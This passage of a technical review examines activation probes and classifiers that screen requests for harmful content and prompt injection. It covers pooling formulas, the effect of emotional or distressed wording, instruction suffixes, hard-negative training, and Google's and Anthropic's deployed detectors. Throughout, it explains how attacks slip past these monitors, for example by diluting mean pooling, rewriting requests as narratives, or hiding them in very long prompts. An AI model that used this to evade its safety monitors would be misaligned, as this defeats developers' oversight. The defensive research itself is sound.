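$$z_{\max}(\text{request and plea}) = \max\{z_{\max}(\text{request}),\, z_{\max}(\text{plea})\} \ge z_{\max}(\text{request})$$

The plea cannot lower the score, so any request that the probe would have flagged without it remains flagged. The same is true when the score is the highest mean over a short window, provided the request is at least as long as the window. This supports the case for probes, but an agitated sentence at the end of a harmless message can also only raise its score or leave it unchanged.

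Mean pooling gives no such protection. If a request has $n$ tokens with an average score of $m$ and the plea has $k$ tokens with an average score of $s$, the new score is

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{nm+ks}{n+k}$$

If a probe's token scores average 2 over a 15-token request and −1 over a 45-token plea, the mean over both is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the probe would flag the request alone but miss it when the plea is added. Attention pooling can avoid this if it learns in training to give most of the weight to the request.

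A last-token probe has a different problem. Zhao and colleagues read the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction, so a plea added after the request moves the reading to the end of the plea. The model can carry information about the request to that position, and Latent Guard's recall of at least 91% on adversarial suffixes suggests that it sometimes does. But those suffixes were mostly meaningless strings of words, and an emotional appeal could affect the activations differently.

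These guarantees about the request's activations don't apply when the emotional text comes first or runs through the whole message, because it can then change the activations of every token that follows, including the harmful ones.

#### Reasons that change the request

Persuasive rewriting changes the request itself, so separate signals for harmfulness and refusal are not enough to protect a probe. When a probe misses a rewritten request, the wording may have hidden the harm, or the new request may be less harmful than the original.

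Jordan provides evidence that the second possibility matters. When 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, were rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused. An explanation of how a kind of fraud works is less useful to a criminal than a script for carrying it out, so a good detector might give the two requests different scores. The Latent Guard test counted a persuasive rewrite as harmful because the original request was harmful. If some rewrites were much milder than the originals, the measured recall would understate how well the detector identified those that were still harmful.

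Human reviewers could check this by labelling each rewrite without seeing the original. They would need to judge each rewrite by what a compliant answer would provide, since a stated educational purpose does not make working attack instructions safe.

#### Aims the request only implies

An implied aim is even harder to detect, because the model may never represent the request as harmful. The question about an ex-partner could come from a stalker or a novelist. Even if the model usually represents harmfulness separately from refusal, a harmfulness probe can't detect a purpose that the activations don't encode.

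The harmfulness signal also varies with the kind of harm. On Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A harmfulness probe may therefore transfer less well to a new kind of harm than a refusal probe, even though harmfulness is the more relevant property.

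An intervention gave a similar result. The researchers subtracted different harmfulness directions from requests about hate, harassment and violence, then asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model answered "No" every time when they subtracted the category's own direction or the one for adult content, but only 32% of the time when they subtracted the one for political campaigning. Transfer therefore depends on which categories the developer has covered.

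Probes can also outperform word-based classifiers on indirectly worded requests and still be unreliable. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes clearly outperformed a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set. Google DeepMind's tests also suggest that indirect requests are harder to detect, since the Gemini probe missed a far larger share of attacks rewritten as stories or spread over several turns than of short attacks.

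The argument is therefore strongest when an openly harmful request is followed by a plea and the probe keeps the highest score. It is weaker for persuasive rewrites, and it gives little reason to expect probes to detect implied aims well. Neither of these two studies directly tests even the strongest case. Wang, Zou and Wu measured refusal under emotional pressure but did not measure a harmfulness signal, which Zhao and colleagues measured only in the absence of such pressure.

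Running a probe on both versions of the 296 requests would provide such a test. The threshold would have to stay the same for both, and adding a neutral passage of the same length instead would show how much of any change came merely from adding text. Reporting flags separately for requests the model refused and accepted would show whether the probe caught the ones the model failed to refuse.

### Distressed or angry messages with no harmful request

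Frightened or angry people may use alarming words for harmless reasons. Someone might write, "I could kill my brother. He deleted my thesis. How do I get it back?" With maximum pooling, "kill" could trigger a flag here, as it did in "Kill frozen process".

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, measured how distress affects whether the model refuses a request. They took 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests from four public benchmarks and put either a calm or a distressed statement in front of each. The two statements were similarly structured, such as "My thoughts are calm" and "My thoughts are racing", and the request stayed the same. They used half the requests to develop their method and the other half for testing.

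Distress made both models more cautious. Averaged across three datasets, refusal of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% on Qwen3-8B. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero on Llama and fell from 1.6% to 0.5% on Qwen.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The test had only 128 harmless requests, so the rise on Llama amounts to about five refusals. For Qwen, the refusal rates imply 27 refusals among the distressed requests, but a separate annotation of the answers lists only 18 of those requests as unanswered. Many of the requests came from XSTest and OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look dangerous, so the results may not apply to a distressed person asking about train times or a broken printer.

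Miao and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe at the end of the chat template to predict refusal. Distress moved harmless requests towards refusal on this probe but did not consistently shift harmful ones. Cancelling the shift that distress caused in selected features lowered refusal by 2.6 points on Llama and 4.9 points on Qwen. A random change of the same size lowered it by 1.8 points on both models, so the evidence for an effect specific to emotion is clearer on Qwen.

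This probe was trained to predict refusal, so the shift in its scores is not a false-positive rate for a harmfulness detector. However, the models refused most harmful requests and answered most harmless ones, so the probe may also have learned some of the harmfulness signal. Distressed harmless messages may also get higher harmfulness scores, but measuring this would require a probe trained on harmfulness and a fixed threshold.

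The closest detection results concern other kinds of harmless text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that harmful-request probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe did poorly on mental-health posts, but it was built to detect serious consequences, so flagging a distressed post can be correct even if the post contains no harmful request.

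Changing emotion inside a model does not reliably reproduce the effect of emotional wording. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) changed activations along a direction for arousal (how calm or agitated a feeling is). Lower arousal raised refusal of XSTest prompts from 8% to 86%, while higher arousal lowered refusal on HarmBench from 87% to 5%. From this result alone, one would expect agitated messages to lead to fewer refusals, but Miao and colleagues found the opposite. When the change in activations was strongest, 29–71% of the outputs were out of distribution, so the refusal rates are hard to interpret.

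Distress combines high arousal with low valence (unpleasant feeling). *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) found that inducing low valence reduced the probability of unsafe behaviour by 52.7% compared with a neutral state. One component of distress may therefore increase refusal while the other reduces it, and their combined effect may differ between models.

Simple probes can read emotion from a model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict the emotion in a text from the last token's activations. Accuracy improved little after layer 10, and the signal was strongest in the middle layers. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) also applied linear probes to users' descriptions of emotional situations. Many harmful-request probes use middle layers too, so a probe could learn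 to treat distress or anger as a sign of harm if those emotions were more common in its harmful training examples.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose distress adds a vector $e$ to a request's pooled activations. A linear probe with weights $w$ then changes its score by $w^\top e$. If harmless scores follow a normal curve and this change equals $\delta$ standard deviations, a threshold that flags 1% of calm harmless messages flags a larger share of distressed ones:

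$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1-\Phi(2.33-\delta)$$

| Increase in score, in standard deviations | False-positive rate on distressed messages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 37% |

These rates are illustrative, since none of the studies above measured $\delta$ for a harmfulness probe. Such an effect would be hard to see in an overall false-positive rate. If 2% of harmless messages were distressed and their scores rose by one standard deviation, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 1.16%.

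## Changes to instructions, pooling and training data that reduce errors

Moving a detector's threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Catching more harmful requests without flagging more harmless ones requires changing how the detector ranks them. Applying an increasing function to the scores, $s' = g(s)$, keeps every pair of requests in the same order, so AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate stay the same.

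*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injection and found that both were overconfident. Dividing their raw scores by a constant of about 2 roughly halved the calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors still flagged 38% and 47% of a set of harmless prompts on security topics, because this threshold flags any prompt with a positive raw score, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change a score's sign.

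Adding an instruction, changing the pooling rule or using different training data can change how a classifier or probe ranks requests. A developer can check for this by comparing recall before and after the change at the same false-positive rate, measured on the same harmless requests.

### Asking the model a question first

A last-token probe can miss harmful content if the model has not carried information about it to the last token. Tillman and Mossing addressed this with prompted probing on a version of GPT-4o:

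1. They converted each conversation to plain text and put it in a new message.
2. After it, they asked whether the passage contained, for example, violence, and told the model to answer "Yes" or "No".
3. They ran the model and took the activations at the last token before its answer, from a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model.
4. They trained a logistic-regression probe on those activations.

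Putting the question last saves computation when a developer checks for several kinds of harm, because the model processes the conversation only once. For a 1,000-token conversation and ten 30-token questions, the model processes about 1,300 tokens, compared with 10,300 if each question comes first. Also mentioning the task before the passage improved results only slightly.

The tests covered harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes generally had a higher AUROC than ordinary last-token probes, especially with few labelled examples. They also transferred at least as well from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations.

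Asking GPT-4o the question and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" was a strong baseline, which the probes beat only with enough training data. Combining the probe with the model's answer gave no substantial gain over the better of the two. Tillman and Mossing also report informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

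The results are AUROCs, and the harassment test had only 373 harmless passages, too few to measure recall reliably at a 1% false-positive rate.

### What the instruction has to ask

Tillman and Mossing's questions always named the property of interest. The gain could therefore have come from the meaning of the question or from asking for any classification at all. To separate these explanations, David and Fomin compared suffixes of similar length that all began with the same words. One stated an unrelated fact about the ocean, one told the model to read the message carefully, and others told it to classify the message.

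The suffixes were tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, each dataset's malicious prompts were ranked against a shared pool of harmless ones.

The method adds little computation. The system appends a suffix of about 29 tokens to the user's message, takes the activations at the suffix's last token, then discards the suffix and continues from the stored computation for the message. The model doesn't have to process the message again, and the suffix doesn't affect its answer.

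The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with a probe that used no suffix. Recall is at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Suffix | Llama: AUROC | Llama: recall | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: recall | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +1.2 | +4.2 | +2.7 | +17.6 |
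| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | +3.2 | +24.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B improved AUROC about as much as the real class names did, but at the strict threshold the real names gave much higher recall on Llama and somewhat higher recall on Gemma. On HarmBench with Llama, the A/B suffix raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.90 but lowered recall from 24% to 5%, while the malicious/benign suffix raised AUROC to 0.91 and recall to 45%. David and Fomin treat the recall results as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its precise size, because recall at 1% varies a lot.

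Adding the malicious/benign suffix raised average recall from 31% to 51% on Llama, from 18% to 42% on Gemma and from 30% to 35% on Qwen. On Llama and Gemma, this improved the trade-off between catching malicious prompts and flagging harmless ones, but the probes still missed about half or more of the malicious prompts. The harmless prompts came from everyday chats and instructions, so the gain may not extend to harmless questions on dangerous topics.

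#### What the A/B result implies

The A/B suffix's benefit can't come from attack vocabulary, because the suffix contains none. But the probe learns from examples labelled malicious or harmless, and it may still rely on vocabulary or phrasing in the user's message. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that the probe detects harm.

A suffix that asks for a classification may work either by making many properties of a message easier to read or by bringing out the model's own judgement of safety. Using the same suffix with a probe for an unrelated property, such as the type of task, would help distinguish these explanations.

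Some of the gain may come from moving the point at which the probe takes its activations. On Gemma, a difference-of-means direction fitted on all but one attack source had an AUROC on the remaining source of 0.74 without a suffix and about 0.93 with any of the suffixes. On Llama, such directions already reached 0.93 without a suffix, yet Llama's probe gained at least as much from classification as Gemma's. Better agreement between the directions therefore can't explain the whole effect.

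The wording mattered less for probes that pool over many tokens. David and Fomin tested four pooling methods at two layers of each model. The fact about the ocean raised AUROC by an average of about 0.9 points across these 24 combinations, and the malicious/benign suffix raised it by about 1.25. So most of the average gain came from adding text, whether or not the text asked for a classification.

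### Pooling over several suspicious windows

Maximum pooling, or a weighted average that strongly favours high scores, can let one biology term trigger a false alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* targets this error in probes that monitor an exchange while the model is still answering. It builds on Anthropic's probe, which averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens. The paper notes that false alarms persisted even though the earlier training data included substantial harmless text from the same field. It attributes part of the problem to a training objective that gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring windows.

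The new objective, SC-TopK, averages the eight highest-scoring windows and calculates the training loss from the result:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k},\qquad z=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T_8}\bar z_t$$

Here $\mathcal T_8$ contains the positions of those eight windows. For harmless exchanges only, the loss also includes 0.01 times a variance penalty:

$$V=\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t},\qquad p_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

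The value $\mu$ is the average window score, weighted by $p_t$. The penalty grows when a few windows score much higher than the rest, so training discourages isolated peaks in harmless text. Harmful exchanges don't receive the penalty because evidence of harm may appear in separate places. Applying it to them worsened detection in most comparisons.

The eight windows can overlap, so a single token can belong to all of them. In the earlier example of one word scoring 9 among words scoring −1, the top eight windows can all contain that word. Each window then scores −0.38, so their average is also −0.38. The formula therefore favours broader evidence but doesn't guarantee that the probe uses it.

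SC-TopK changes how the probe learns its weights. In use, the probe tracks a running average of window scores, as Anthropic's probe does, rather than selecting eight windows.

#### Results on biology and chemistry

The researchers trained the biology probes on attacks that hide a request in fragments or disguise the answer. One test set combined about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other contained biology conversations collected in-house, some of which violated policy.

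The main measure was log-space AUROC, which covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives equal weight to each tenfold range. The table shows the average over the two biology test sets.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, from the Gemini work | 56.5% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Anthropic's window method | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Anthropic's method with the variance penalty | 69.0% | 63.2% | 72.8% |
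| Top eight windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Top eight windows with the penalty (SC-TopK) | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Most of the improvement came from averaging the top eight windows. The paper also reports that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% compared with strong streaming baselines. This figure is probably in percentage points, because the paper also describes the 16.8-point gain in log-space AUROC on Llama as a 16.80% increase. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%. Because recall improved at a fixed false-positive rate, the new objective improved the trade-off between recall and false positives rather than just moving the threshold.

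The other baselines were probes with mean, softmax and attention pooling, and a fine-tuned text classifier. On the in-house biology conversations, SC-TopK scored 68.3% on Llama, compared with 53.5% for the next-best probe. The fine-tuned classifier scored about the same as SC-TopK across the two biology sets but lower on chemistry (66.4% against 76.3%). On the six general high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, the classifier scored 74.0% and SC-TopK scored 66.5%.

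In a chemistry comparison, SC-TopK beat Anthropic's objective by only 1.7 to 2.8 points. The choice of activations mattered more. The chemistry results improved by 6.6 to 12 points when probes used the outputs of the model's feed-forward (MLP) blocks instead of the usual residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

One test measured errors on alarming vocabulary more directly. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote harmless prompts that placed 64 biology terms in settings such as crossword clues and typo corrections. A second model rated how suspicious the prompts were, and the researchers kept the 448 rated clearly innocent. Every probe and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on this set than on the main biology tests. SC-TopK, which was designed to reduce this kind of error, improved modestly on Anthropic's method, with an AUROC 1.5 points higher on Llama and 2.7 points higher on Qwen.

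SC-TopK correctly did not flag a request for names of fictional diseases that included "Neo-Ebola", but most probes still flagged questions about spreading a disease in the video game *Plague Inc.* Long technical conversations also remain difficult. A biologist may use sensitive terms throughout a discussion, so that many windows score highly, and requiring several high-scoring windows then does little to prevent false flags.

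### Adding hard negatives to the training data

Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can greatly lower its recall. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) adjusted a detector's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words associated with injections. The detector then caught only 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA.

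Hard negatives, which are harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones, teach a detector that words like "kill" can appear in harmless requests. Labelling "Kill frozen process" harmless would have done this for the toy probe. For Kramár and colleagues, suitable examples also include requests to review code for vulnerabilities and questions from people learning on security platforms. Matched-pair training is a stricter version of the same idea.

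A toy example shows why this may fail for a topic left out of the added harmless questions. Suppose a support vector machine trains on harmful requests about security and biology, plus ordinary harmless requests about other topics. Each request has one activation for its topic and another for a harmful action. The developer then adds harmless security questions but no harmless biology questions. A positive score means "harmful".

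| How the model represents a harmful action | Harmless security question, before → after | Harmless biology question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One signal shared by all topics | −0.33 → −1 | −0.33 → −1 |
| A separate signal for each topic | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0 |

Harmful requests score 1 throughout. The security examples also improve the score for the biology question when the signal is shared, but with separate signals the question stays on the boundary, where any small variation could cause a flag. Maruyama and Pace found partly similar directions for different kinds of harm, so real models may fall between these cases.

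#### Which examples correct which errors

Kale and Vishwanath trained probes to detect injections in the output of tools used by AI agents. They varied the training examples while keeping the model, layer and classifier the same. They added copies of attacked conversations with the injection removed, and "look-alikes", which are harmless notices formatted like an attack. The table gives medians over six models. The first three results are for applications the probe had seen in training, with a threshold of 0.5. The last is for attacks that fooled an agent in a new application, with a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

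| Examples added | Injection-free conversations flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Other harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks caught, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% | 85% | 76% |
| Injection-free copies | 22% | 89% | 50% | 91% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 74% |
| Both | 16% | 9% | 26% | 78% |

Each kind of example mainly corrected the error it illustrated. Some of the improvement also extended to harmless instructions that no probe had trained on, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Transfer to other formats was weaker. After training on the full set, which also included attacks rewritten as plain text, the probe flagged 11% of look-alikes in the format used for training but 49% in two other formats.

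With the full set, AUROC for distinguishing attacks from injection-free copies rose from 0.92 to 0.98 in familiar applications, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 in new ones. In new applications, at a threshold of 0.5, the share of injection-free copies flagged fell from 39% to 6%, but the share of plain-text attacks caught also fell, from 89% to 58%. Much of the reduction in false alarms in new applications therefore came from lower scores overall, which has a similar effect to raising the threshold.

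#### The same topic from a different source

Shire and Kim found that hard negatives can fail even when the topic stays the same. They retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT with the same settings but added 419 hard negatives, which were harmless prompts containing security language. They tested on 600 prompts written for the study, on subjects such as security education and attack analysis, and on 872 security-related prompts from public collections of chats and instructions.

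| Detector | Written prompts flagged, before → after | Public prompts flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

Retraining hardly changed F1 on familiar data. Running the original detectors at the retrained detectors' thresholds left the overall false-positive rate close to its original level, so the change in thresholds does not explain the drop in false positives. The detectors had learned to handle prompts similar to the added examples, but this helped little or not at all on the public prompts. Using between 100 and 419 hard negatives made no consistent difference to results on the public prompts.

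Sentence form explains part of the remaining problem. Before retraining, DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts with an instruction-like structure, such as "act as a…", and 25% of the others. Accounting for this structure also reduced the effect of a prompt's source. Hard negatives drawn from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test them.

These training-data experiments all concern prompt injection, and none leaves a subject such as biology out of the training data. A direct test for harmful requests would train two probes on the same model, both with hard negatives on every topic except biology, and add harmless biology questions to the training data of only one. Comparing their recall on harmful biology requests at the same false-positive rate would show whether hard negatives on other topics are enough.

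## What developers report from systems in use

Google and Anthropic both use activation probes to screen live requests and have published error rates for them. Kramár and colleagues report that their experiments informed the design of the probes that now detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates they published come from test sets for Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from the deployed system. Anthropic has published flag rates for real traffic, but with less detail about the users whose requests are flagged.

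### Google DeepMind's cyber probes

The probes were trained on only 3,175 examples. The test covered nine kinds of prompt, four of which were not in the training data. The table gives the share of harmless prompts flagged or attacks missed by the team's chosen probe and by Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt.

| Kind of prompt | In training? | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
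| Harmless coding prompts flagged | Similar traffic | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | Yes | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | Yes | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Harmless, very long prompts flagged | No | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short, direct attacks missed | Yes | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | Yes | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | No | 3.0% | 6.1% |
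| Attacks using published jailbreaks missed | No | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks woven into a narrative missed | No | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The kinds of prompt left out of training were not always the hardest. The probe missed few published jailbreaks, although it had seen none in training. It missed over a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test, having trained on only 41. Narratives were the hardest for both detectors, as expected, because indirect wording removes the usual signs of harm. A separate model checked that Gemini's answers to the narratives were still harmful, so the misses were not simply requests that the rewriting had made safe.

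At the same miss rate on short attacks, the probe flagged about half as many harmless security questions as Flash but more than twice as many coding prompts. If these rates held in use, Flash would raise fewer false alarms overall unless security questions made up more than about 5% of the harmless prompts. The comparison on security questions is also imprecise because the test sets appear to be small. The percentages are consistent with 149 short questions, of which the probe flagged 10 and Flash 21, and 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged 7 and Flash 12. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 61 is about 6% to 22%.

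The researchers tried eight other detection prompts with Flash, but each one traded missed attacks for false alarms.

Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%, with flags on unrelated prompts penalised most heavily. Kramár and colleagues' table puts a variant of the probe at 2.50%, also worse than Flash, although they write at one point that this variant outperforms all the language models. The results better support their more cautious claim that the probes perform comparably to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

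### Why long prompts defeated the older probes

The very long prompts consist mostly of computer code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks in them. Suppose a harmful request has $k$ tokens with an average score of $m$, and the other $n-k$ tokens average $-c$. With a threshold of zero, the probe flags the prompt only if

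$$m > \frac{(n-k)\,c}{k}$$

With $c = 1$, the tokens of a 50-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt would have to average about 18,000. If the same request were in a 100-token prompt, they would only have to average above 1.

An ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. For $k$ harmful tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens to get half of the attention weight, their raw query values must exceed the others by $\ln((n-k)/k)$. With 50 harmful tokens, that gap is 2.9 in a 1,000-token prompt and 9.8 in a 900,000-token one. The training attacks were all under 10,000 tokens, so training did little to produce such a large gap. Kramár and colleagues attribute the problem to over-triggering on long prompts, but their table shows that the probe missed attacks and raised no false alarms on the harmless long prompts.

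The selected probe applies attention within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. For one of its ten query–value pairs, with $y_j$ for the activations after a small neural network and $a_j$ for the attention weights, the score is

$$z = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The denominator makes the weights in each window add up to one, so code outside the window can't dilute a harmful request. This change reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 3%, even though the training data contained no long prompts.

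Taking a maximum raises the risk of a false alarm with every additional window. A prompt of 900,000 tokens has almost 900,000 windows. If they were independent, a false-positive rate of 1.2% for the whole prompt would allow only about one false alarm in 73 million windows. Other probes that relied on a maximum raised too many false alarms. One that used the highest single-token score missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Another, which used the highest value of a running average, flagged 14% of those prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations.

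Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of the long attacks and flagging 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. An automated search through about 2,500 designs produced a third option with a weighted error of 2.53%. The researchers could not distinguish that design from the selected probe after allowing for chance differences between training runs.

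### What the Gemini cascade gained

The Gemini cascade sends Flash only the prompts with mid-range probe scores. At its best setting, it had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. This is possible because the two make different mistakes. For example, the probe missed fewer published jailbreaks, while Flash missed fewer narratives.

Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. They say in one place that the best setting passes 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another that it passes about 3%. If every prompt cost the same to check, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as checking every prompt with Flash, so the fiftieth probably refers to a different setting.

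The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the researchers identified the best points by plotting results on the test data.

### Anthropic's written lists of topics

Anthropic's approach starts from a written "constitution" made up of a list of harmful subjects to block and a list of harmless ones (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and producing restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes household products, common medicines and school chemistry.

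A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers on the topics in both lists. The developers filter out refusals, then translate, paraphrase and otherwise transform the examples for variety. They add ordinary harmless text and train one classifier on requests and another on answers.

The answer classifier gives a new score after each token and stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. If $z_t$ is its raw score at token $t$, training uses the prediction

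$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

The value of $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, one high score in the middle of a harmless answer adds to the loss at every later token. This matches deployment, where one high score cuts off the rest of the answer.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the examples from the harmless list, but kept the ordinary harmless text. They report that including those examples improved robustness by over 40%, but do not say whether this is a relative change or a difference in percentage points.

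Training on harmless examples can improve the detection of attacks because it can let the developer set a lower threshold. Suppose attacks score between 3 and 9, and harmless chemistry questions score up to 6. A threshold that lets all those questions through misses every attack between 3 and 6. If training on the harmless list lowers the questions' scores to 2 at most, a threshold just above 2 catches all the attacks. When Sharma and colleagues removed one group of harmless topics at a time, performance fell whichever group they removed, especially in the answer classifier.

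Harmless examples can also resemble harmful ones too closely to be labelled reliably. The researchers left out the "benign" examples from their automated attack generator for this reason. Hard negatives therefore help only if the labelling rule can separate them from harmful requests.

### What the 0.38% refusal rate measures

In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.24 to 0.59), or about 19 conversations.

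The figure applies to an improved set of classifiers for chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested these classifiers with automated attacks. The protected model blocked 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a different set, the prototype. None of them found a method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A third set, which used the improved training method and the prototype's broader list of topics, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

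False alarms were much more common on chemistry than on general traffic.

| Material | Blocked by the chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Exam questions on chemistry (MMLU) | 1.5% |
| Users' chemistry conversations (WildChat) | 3.4% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |

The figures for Claude.ai and WildChat exclude the model's own refusals. People rarely phrase their questions like those in GPQA, so a working chemist would not necessarily have a quarter of their requests blocked. But even in ordinary conversations, the rates for chemistry users and for all users differ by a factor of about nine. Larger classifiers flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some errors came from limited knowledge of chemistry.

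### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues replaced this design with a cascade. The first stage is a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, and the second is a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the result is −0.6. With a threshold of zero, the exchange passes, even though the probe alone would have flagged it. Averaging is more useful when detectors make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either detector alone.

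The probe's training also addresses a problem with scoring an exchange before it is finished. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin in exactly the same way. If every position counted equally in the loss, training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average score over the latest 16 tokens. If an exchange had just two positions, scoring −3 and 2, the second would get 99.3% of the weight. The probe can then give a low score to a harmless beginning with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm dominates the loss for a harmless exchange.

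Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%, including correct flags. Only about one in 110 of the forwarded exchanges was flagged, so refusing users based on the probe's score alone at this threshold would have been far more disruptive.

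Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from different classifiers used on an older model. Their comparison of four designs shows a smaller drop.

| Design | Relative compute | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
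| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single-exchange classifier.

The attack results are less precise than they look in the table. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious weakness, a method that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Because they found only one, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide even if the attempts were independent. It runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, which includes the oldest design's rate of 18.7.

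### Checks by outsiders

In Anthropic's bounty programme, people from outside the company tested how well its system resists attack, although Anthropic paid them and set the questions. The UK and US government AI security institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked across the target questions against the cascade of two text classifiers, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

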